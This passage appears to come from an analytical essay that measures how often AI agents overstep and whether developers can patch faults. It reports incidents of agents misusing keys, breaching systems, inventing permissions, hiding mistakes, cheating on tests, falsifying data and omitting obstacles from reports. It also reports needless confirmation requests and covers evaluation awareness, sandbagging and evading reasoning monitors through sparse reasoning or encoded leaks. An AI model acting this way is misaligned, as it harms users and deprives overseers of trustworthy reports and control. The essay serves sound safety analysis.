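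RLHF also has its own weakness when raters see only the final answer. They can't tell whether an agent took a figure from a public table or got the same figure by misusing somebody else's key, so training on their comparisons can't make that misuse less common.

Developers could close that gap by showing everything the agent did to raters or to a model that applies a constitution. The preference score would then counteract the task reward. On the impossible task from the earlier example, the shortcut earns 1 point more than an honest report of failure. The preference score would have to subtract about 1.46 points on the same scale to reduce the shortcut's rate from 0.1% to the serious ceiling of 1 in 100,000. A penalty of 0.9 points would look severe to the people who set it, but the shortcut would still become more common.

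Most of the incidents also involved unfinished models. The model that accessed the Medicare service lacked the usual safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still in training when it wrote instructions to hide its mistakes. Some of these models may have behaved better by the time customers could have used them. The incidents are therefore good evidence that task training creates the problem, but much weaker evidence about how much of it remains after the rest of a developer's training. Measuring that requires data on how often finished models take such actions.

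### How often agents overstep

OpenAI's search for past incidents gives a very rough idea of scale. The company has been reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If those organisations accounted for 10,000 bad runs out of 2 billion, the rate would be 0.5 per 100,000. That is half the ceiling for serious failures, but agents would still have accessed more than 100 organisations' systems without permission.

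That figure doesn't show that the agents are safe, because the number of bad runs is a guess, the review isn't finished, and many of the runs probably had no internet connection, so they couldn't have affected anybody outside OpenAI. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but its agents have broken into other organisations' systems, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

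Monitoring can give a better estimate of how often agents misbehave than a list of incidents can, because it also covers the runs in which nothing went wrong. AiNews describes how OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents for actions that depart from what the user intended, break policy or deceive. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended this kind of monitoring to every customer request in which Astra uses tools, so it now collects the data it would need to calculate a rate for customers.

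The nearest available figure comes from a simulation in which OpenAI had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, carry out more than 54,000 tasks based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In its safety overview, OpenAI says Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Secondary reports put the counts at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. These fit the ratio but are unconfirmed, because the overview doesn't include them.

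| Model | Reported flags | Per 100,000 tasks | 95% interval | One flag in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 135 | 106 to 170 | 740 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 63 | 44 to 88 | 1,590 tasks |

If the counts are right, the difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance. A user who assigns ten tasks a day would see a serious flag about once every 159 working days with Astra and once every 74 with Sol.

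Astra would still be far above the ceiling of 1 serious failure per 100,000 tasks unless about 98% of its flags were false alarms or trivial. That is conceivable, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 task in 2,000 would produce 27 false alarms in 54,000 tasks. Subtracting 27 from each count would leave 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, so the improvement may also be larger than the raw counts suggest. Astra's 7 cases would still be about 13 per 100,000, which is above the ceiling.

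OpenAI's staff are also unusual customers because they know what coding agents get wrong and presumably give better instructions than a small business that has just connected an agent to its accounts. The tools were simulated too, and Astra may not behave as well when it isn't being tested. On the evidence so far, a finished model in 2026 is much better than its predecessor but probably does not pass.

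### Tests that put agents under pressure

Rates are far higher in tests of specific temptations. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it "significantly less likely" than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take more access than it needed or get round controls. Secondary reports say that unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. Those percentages don't appear in OpenAI's overview either, so they deserve no more weight than the counts of flags.

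A rate of 6.8% is about 108 times the flag rate in the coding simulation, but the two could easily both be right. A test of unauthorised payments presumably gives the agent an opportunity to make one every time, while most coding tasks offer no comparable temptation. In ordinary use,

rate of overstepping = share of tasks with a temptation × chance of giving in to it

If 1% of tasks offer a temptation and the agent gives in 6.8% of the time, it will overstep in 68 of every 100,000 tasks. To meet the serious ceiling with the same share of tempting tasks, the agent could give in no more than once in 1,000 temptations.

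Tests that put a model under pressure are a good measure of how likely it is to give in, but they don't measure how often such pressure arises in ordinary use. Few office tasks resemble the blackmail scenarios that Anthropic used to test Claude, for example. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found concerning behaviour from every model in simulated environments, but considered none egregiously misaligned.

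The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. This makes it hard to dismiss reward hacking as the fault of one badly trained model. But a model that cheats once in 1,000 runs counts the same here as one that cheats in half of them, although only the second would be useless in an office.

The calculation also requires the share of ordinary tasks that tempt an agent to overstep, which is missing. In OpenAI's incidents, the temptation usually came from an obstacle, such as an unavailable figure or a missing file. Developers could count how often agents meet such obstacles in customers' tasks, then report the rate of overstepping for those tasks separately. That rate would be more useful than the overall rate to anyone deciding whether to let an agent do research unsupervised, because information is very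 often missing in research.

Ordinary requests can also put an agent under this pressure. A customer who writes "find this figure by five o'clock, whatever it takes" is acting in good faith and almost certainly doesn't want the agent to break the law. A test of ordinary use should include such requests as often as they occur in real use.

### What users have reported

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 698 incidents from users' posts between October 2025 and March 2026. Unlike most of OpenAI's cases, these came from real use. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) lists some of the kinds of incident. Agents changed live databases without approval, and one that lost access took over another agent's account. Others invented messages giving them permission to do something prohibited, then did it. One kept up a deception for months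 about a system that didn't exist.

The study can't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the users' agents completed without trouble or what share of incidents people post about. Suppose users gave agents a billion tasks over those six months and the researchers found every post about an incident. If people posted about 1 incident in 10, the true rate would be about 0.7 per 100,000, which is below the ceiling for serious failures. If they posted about 1 in 1,000, it would be about 70 per 100,000.

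These reports could overstate or understate the problem. People post about what is strange or funny, some exaggerate, and some were probably provoking the agent. But users can report only what they notice. Andrew knew about the cancelled gym place because the agent told him, whereas a user who got the invented figures for the California county would probably not have realised they were false.

Affected organisations may not notice either. Kwon agreed at the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, two outside researchers found the wiki by searching the internet, and OpenAI already knew about it but had decided it wasn't a security incident and hadn't disclosed it.

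The 698 incidents therefore can't show whether agents pass the test, but they do mean we can no longer argue, as Robert_AIZI did in 2023, that a lack of examples from ordinary use is evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur there. Even if nine in ten of the posts were exaggerated or provoked, about 70 real cases would remain from six months of ordinary use.

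## Whether failures can be corrected and stay corrected

The 2023 claim could still be true even if misbehaviour rates are high, because Robert_AIZI also counted a failure as solved if developers could easily patch it. To pass the test, developers must bring the rate below its ceiling within 90 days without breaking anything else, and the fix must hold in the next release. Developers have often reduced a fault within weeks, but several of those faults came back in a later model.

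### Ways to patch a model

A developer can try to correct a fault within hours by rewriting the system prompt. The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the fault can return whenever the model fails to follow the new instruction. The edit also affects all users at once and can cause new faults. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on such an edit.

A filter blocks particular requests or replies, and a monitor watches for bad actions by an agent. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use came "with significant compute cost", though it regards the model's own alignment as the main protection. Filters miss some harmful content and block some legitimate work. Stricter refusals also block some legitimate work. OpenAI tightened refusals in GPT-6.2, released in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the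 company acknowledges that this restricts some legitimate security research and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

A developer can also remove the tool that makes a failure possible. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Removing web access prevents an agent from misusing a key it finds online, but also from doing useful work such as looking up health spending for a customer.

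Only further training changes what the model itself tends to do. This usually takes weeks or months, and training against one fault can worsen another because the same network produces all the replies. Developers can repla model with an earlier version in about a day, but this helps only if the earlier version behaved better, and users lose whatever the new version did well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

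On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

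The formula for RLHF shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, users' ratings score it 1 point above, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. Let β be 0.2, and suppose the model initially flatters users in 20% of its replies. Training on the main signal alone cuts this to 0.17%. Giving users' ratings a tenth of the weight raises it to 0.46%, two tenths to 1.2% and three tenths to 3.3%. Each step multiplies the rate by about 2.7, so three small changes can make flattery about 20 times as common while the total reward is still higher for the frank reply.

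OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy. Its standard pre-launch evaluations generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users couldn't detect it either, because the trial measured whether people liked the new version, and they seemed to. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

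OpenAI's safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its checks were therefore weakest in ordinary use, where the forum post had assumed the problem was solved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This case is as close to "easily patchable" as any on record, but the repair depended on having a better version to return to. Going back could only restore the earlier level of sycophancy, and OpenAI published no rate from before or after the repair.

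### Misbehaviour rates across four releases

Williams and colleagues give production rates per 100,000 assistant turns for nine kinds of disallowed content in four models that OpenAI released over about seven months.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
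| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Other sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Of the table's 27 changes from one model to the next, 14 are rises and 13 are falls. If OpenAI's fixes had generally lasted, falls would outnumber rises. The clearest success is in non-violent wrongdoing, which declined steadily, by 63% in all. But most of that improvement probably concerns users who asked for help with wrongdoing, and the 2023 claim doesn't cover them.

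Hate, extremism, harassment and sexual content involving minors all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Separate fixes would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in all four categories. They probably share a cause, such as how the model treats offensive material in general, and OpenAI may not have been targeting any of them individually.

The changes in the hate figures are too large to be explained by chance. Based on the published sample sizes, the last rise is from about 36 cases in 200,000 conversations to about 273 in 700,000, a difference of more than five standard errors. The early extremism figures are much less reliable. The fall from 2.0 to 0.8 is a difference of about two cases, and 0.1 would be less than one case in the 200,000 conversations listed for GPT-5.

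A shift in what users ask for could also change the rates. Deployment simulation helps rule this out because it can give the old and new models the same conversations. The table compares its results for hate with the changes in real traffic.

| Change of model | Real traffic | Same conversations for both models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 to 38.0 | 12.2 to 20.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 to 17.8 | 37.9 to 27.6 |
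| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 to 39.0 | 14.3 to 25.1 |

The simulated rate moves in the same direction as the real one each time, so the models themselves changed. Measured as ratios, the change of model accounts for most of the last rise but less than half of the two earlier shifts. The rest must come from different users, different system prompts or errors in the simulation.

Rates also drift while a single model is in use. This drift is typically larger than the change between releases, although the categories that varied most changed more between releases. Some of the drift may come from patches, since OpenAI was updating system prompts during these periods. The GPT-5.4 data covers only 12 to 26 March 2026, so it wouldn't reflect a later fix to that model.

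Honesty got worse between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 turns. New kinds of request can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.4 lied about tools at a similarly high rate when it answered GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation. Fabricated facts rose by about a fifth, while concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work hardly changed.

Two other faults became rarer over the same period. "Confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6. False claims to be working in the background fell from 16.0 to 8.3. Users notice both faults more easily than an invented search result that looks real. In one conversation that Sheahan describes, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop.

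### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 has a habit of doing arithmetic through a pretended web search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which implies that something in training rewarded it. For example, a reward for using the web would encourage a model to open the browser even when it had nothing to look up.

OpenAI says that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of GPT-5-series releases. That rate was presumably higher than the 322 per 100,000 turns for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-5.1 still scored clearly better than GPT-5 on honesty and correctness under Sheahan's method, which looks for faults through users' reactions. Both findings could be right, because a user who gets the correct sum has no reason to react badly to a search that never took place.

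GPT-5.2 followed about a month later, and the rate fell to 11.0, a drop of more than 96% if the estimate for GPT-5.1 is right. OpenAI had presumably removed whatever rewarded the behaviour. In GPT-5.4 the rate more than tripled, to 35.2. That is still far below the estimate for GPT-5.1, so most of the improvement survived. The remaining harm is small, since someone who gets 10 replies a day would see about 1.3 of these false searches a year. But OpenAI already knew about this fault and had a grader for it, and the simulation still forecast a fall when the rate in fact rose.

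Reward hacking in general has been more persistent than this form of it. METR, an independent tester of advanced models, gave software tasks to a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. These were tests rather than customers' tasks, but the results give reason to doubt that correcting one kind of cheating removes the tendency to cheat.

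### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI's public statements gave no rates.

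The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it also carried on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it overcome obstacles. The earlier calculation showed the same conflict, since rewarding an agent for admitting failure made it cheat less but give up more often.

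After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch even when users liked the model. The shelving suggests that it kept the promise at least once. But it released GPT-5.5 even though the model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when tested on simulated coding work before release.

Shelving a model protects its would-be users, but it doesn't show that the developer can remove the fault. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 50 days later with a lighter model called Sol, is better evidence of that. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI says that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. If those tests covered the limits that GPT-6.1 had overstepped, the fault had fallen back to roughly its level in GPT-6 Astra within two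 months.

The other fault seems to have persisted in part. OpenAI shelved an earlier model partly for misreporting its work before it released GPT-6.2. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the previous public version, to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent with this fault might fail to open one of five spreadsheets, add up the other four and present the total without mentioning the gap. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause.

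### Why some failures return

Developers train each new model with a different mix of data and rewards, so a penalty large enough to suppress a fault in one release may be too small in the next. A defender of the 2023 claim could reply that bugs also return in ordinary software, and that this doesn't make them unfixable. Programmers keep a test for each bug they fix and run it before every release.

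OpenAI's Challenging Prompts serve a similar purpose. They gave a useful warning about hate but none about extremism. The share of unsafe replies to the hate prompts fell from 15.9% in GPT-5.1 to 2.1% in GPT-5.2, then rose to 5.7% in GPT-5.4, matching the pattern in real traffic. A language model can pass on every old prompt and still fail on new ones, so tests of this kind offer less protection than they do for conventional software.

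None of OpenAI's cases can be shown to meet the test's standard for a patch. OpenAI gave no rates for the GPT-4o repair, and the improvement on hateful content lasted for one release. Calculator hacking fell no lower than 11.0 per 100,000, which is above the ceiling of 10 for all minor failures combined. Other developers may have done better, but there is no comparable series of production rates for their models.

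Developers have had most success with faults that users notice and dislike, such as needless questions, and with requests for criminal help, which a model can refuse with little inconvenience to honest users. Users could also see GPT-4o's flattery, though many liked it at first. Invented tool results and reports that leave out obstacles, by contrast, make the work look better than it is. A grader who sees only the final answer will tend to reward them, so each new round of training can bring them back.

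## Whether models behave the same when they are not being tested

Much of the evidence about agents, and some of the evidence about honesty, comes from tests that developers ran before release. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is with real users. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and it matters even to someone who cares only about how models behave.

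Failure rates from production traffic largely avoid this problem because the requests come from real users. But severe failures are too rare to show up in a sample of conversations, so checking whether a model meets the 2023 claim's standard for them requires targeted tests, which a model can easily recognise.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model that can recognise a test may not reason about it, or may do so without changing its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured recognition and reasoning separately for GPT-5.2. To measure recognition, they gave finished transcripts to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. To measure reasoning, they used monitors to search the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written while it worked. One monitor looked for statements that somebody was evaluating the model's alignment (whether it acts as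 its developers intend). Another looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader would score the reply.

The table compares scheming and reward-hacking tests with real conversations and deployment simulation. The scheming tests look for signs that a model would covertly work against the people it serves, and the reward-hacking tests include impossible coding tasks.

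| Measure | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Real conversations | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.2 label the transcript a test | 99.99% | 100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

GPT-5.2 also recognised tests unrelated to safety, such as mathematics problems, at least 98.9% of the time. Most of the clues came from the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The label "test" therefore often means only that a transcript looks like an exam.

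How far awareness could distort a score depends on which row of the table we use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it is aware of a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with real users. If it is aware in a share a of its test runs, then

real rate = measured rate / (1 − a)

On the scheming tests, the real failure rate depends on how often the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Estimating this from the share of runs in which the model mentions an alignment test puts the real rate at 1.4 times the measured one. Using the share in which it reasons about oversight puts it at 2.6 times. But if the model changes its behaviour whenever it is able to recognise a test, the real rate could be 10,000 times the measured one. A 2.6-fold error is smaller than the gap between the ceilings for minor and serious failures, but a 10,000-fold error would make the test useless.

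Finding out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is harder. Williams and colleagues' monitors flagged it as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But a monitor can only interpret the model's reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the decision. A better experiment would be to change the model's awareness and measure whether its behaviour changes.

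Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment science team. Anthropic found a dataset that was making the model much more aware of being tested and removed it. The finished model was much less aware and much less misaligned. If its good scores had depended on this awareness, they should have got worse. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress Anthropic has made. He gives no figures, and removing a dataset may change a model in other ways. He also says he can't speak for other companies' models.

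### GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", the news site Transformer reports. Much of the argument about that claim concerns one test. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden string, or flag. It then added a honeypot, a second flag planted as bait in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack.

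With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Very few ordinary users set a task like this, but several of OpenAI's incidents arose in a similar situation, where an agent couldn't finish its task by permitted means.

OpenAI reports smaller improvements on tests closer to office work. The table gives the share of runs or tasks in which each model misbehaved. The last row confirms the rates calculated earlier from secondary reports.

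| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| The same, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
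| Received a serious flag on a simulated staff coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The earlier figures for unauthorised transactions, 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra, come from tests without the rules that customers get by default. With those rules, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%, so Astra's advantage was much smaller.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than Sol's does, even when nobody has told the model to hide anything. OpenAI measures this by having a second model answer questions about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. When the second model could see only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol in most comparisons.

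Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, often leaving out the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes writing almost nothing. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed. In a test called Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. If the change was a patient's own opinion, as the name suggests, a grader reading that reasoning could miss the sycophancy. However, Astra's final answers, which are the part a patient reads, mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did.

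Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because, in one test, the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. Both models leaked the same confidential figures as part of a covert task. Astra hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

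OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, wrote online that he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. This is only a suspicion, but Williams's job is to look for such behaviour, and OpenAI's tests can't rule it out.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objection

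Particular kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to almost zero, but this did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research. Transformer reports that he said it looked like "whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI might have suppressed specific problems without changing what caused them.

Training with rewards could teach a model to cheat only where the grader won't notice. On tasks where the grader would notice, a model with this habit does the same honest work as one that never cheats and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. On tasks where the grader misses the cheating, the selective cheater earns more, so training favours it. Better graders shrink that advantage, but they can't remove it while they still miss some cases.

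A model that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught would also do well on the honeypot test, because an attack on a testing system during a test is likely to be detected. Other critics have pointed to the table, which shows that misbehaviour disappeared from the most contrived tests but persisted in more realistic work. They take this as a sign that Astra learned to avoid particular traps.

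The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Attacking a system outside the assignment is plainly wrong, so a model could learn to stop doing it altogether. The workplace tests use ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the same model could still do something wrong by mistake. Recognizing a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well. Sol reasoned about how the honeypot was set up and still attacked it in more than half of its runs.

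### OpenAI's case that the improvement is real

OpenAI's best reply is that it didn't train Astra to pass these tests. It devised the tests on refusals and warnings after Astra had finished training, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. It developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and says that it created no honeypot training environments to target it. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and OpenAI argues that what Astra learned there carried over to the tests. Keeping the tests out of training makes it less likely that Astra memorised the right response to each one, but a habit of cheating only when nobody will notice could carry over in the same way.

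The simulated coding tasks are better evidence on that point because they began as real work by OpenAI's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed it.

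Unvoiced awareness might explain why Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise misbehaved as often as Sol, it would have to suspect a test in 53% of the tasks to produce that difference. That is more than five times the share in which it voiced that suspicion. OpenAI also asked Sol to compare real runs with simulated ones, and Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation therefore gave Sol few clues, though Astra may be better at spotting them.

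The monitor may also have missed some misbehaviour, since it relies partly on reasoning that has become less informative. To explain the whole difference this way, it would have to miss 53% of the serious actions that it would have caught in Sol. Smaller effects could also combine to explain the difference. If Astra silently suspected a test in 30% of tasks and the monitor missed a third of its misbehaviour in the rest, the two models could be equally bad.

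That combination seems unlikely, because many serious actions leave visible traces. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. A monitor could recognise this behaviour from the actions alone. Astra probably does behave better than Sol in ordinary coding work, though the true improvement may be smaller than 53%.

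### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions first, to win the trust of a project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

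Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If it attacked only because it knew nobody could get hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act in real life. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that becomes careless when it thinks a task is fake could harm a real user whose request looks like an exercise.

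Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to look for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

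Apollo is right to be cautious about Astra's motives, but awareness of being tested in half the runs can't by itself explain a 200-fold fall in falsified labels. By the earlier formula, it could hide only about half of the misbehaviour. To explain the rest, awareness would have to be present in nearly every run and mostly missing from the written reasoning, which is hard to rule out because Astra's reasoning is sparse.

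### What good conduct shows about motives and later models

The 2023 claim would still be true if a model behaved well for a bad reason. Suppose Astra refrains from misusing passwords only because it expects a monitor to notice. As long as OpenAI monitors every customer request in which Astra uses tools, its expectation is correct and customers get an agent that doesn't misuse passwords. The reason matters when the monitor fails or a later model learns to evade it.

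Leike is more optimistic about such problems than he has ever been. Early in 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on tests and resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, which made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then added example answers, new training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Misbehaviour of the kind seen in the blackmail scenarios fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Leike says it has stayed there. This supports the part of the 2023 claim about patching, at least for faults that developers can see.

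But Leike's main measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. He calls it very imperfect, and it doesn't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. He also thinks alignment is still on "easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way. He hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and trustworthy enough to work on that harder problem.

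Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further, leaving his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under control. He argues that a model trained on human writing already understands human values fairly well, so developers don't have to teach it those values from scratch. He also argues that developers don't have to succeed on the first attempt, because new models need a lot of capital and improve gradually. That makes any single model unlikely to gain a decisive advantage before people can learn from their mistakes.

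This is a serious argument against the older fear that one failure would be fatal, but it depends on developers noticing mistakes, and models like Astra make some mistakes harder to notice. A model can also understand a value without acting on it. GPT-5.4 stated things as fact that its own reasoning indicated were false, so those failures didn't happen because it didn't know what honesty required.

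Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that developers have succeeded so far because they can read a transcript, see what went wrong and train against it. The misaligned models they have caught were also easy to catch, since they wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and took invented scenarios to be real. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide bad reasoning and behavior better. Astra's awareness of tests and its sparse reasoning fit that prediction, although neither is evidence of a bad motive.

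Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and working on them for months may require stable long-term goals. A model whose goals differed from its developers' would then have a reason to appear well behaved, to keep training from changing its goals. Rewards based on results couldn't correct it, because its results would look good. He says developers have not yet seriously faced this problem because they have done little training of this kind.

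None of these three researchers is answering the 2023 question. When Hubinger calls current models pretty well aligned, he is judging whether they have dangerous aims, and a chatbot without such aims can still invent a reference. Even if a chatbot never invented anything, we would learn little from that about how a model smarter than its overseers would behave.

OpenAI's leaders make a similar distinction between the present model and later ones. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that OpenAI would stop scaling up its models if its ability to monitor them fell below a certain level, though Transformer notes that the level is unclear. According to IT Brief UK, he has also warned that no AI company is good enough at alignment and monitoring to keep scaling at full speed for long. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety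 thresholds. OpenAI can hold that view and still sell Astra because it considers Astra better behaved than Sol, and his warning is about models whose behaviour nobody may be able to check.
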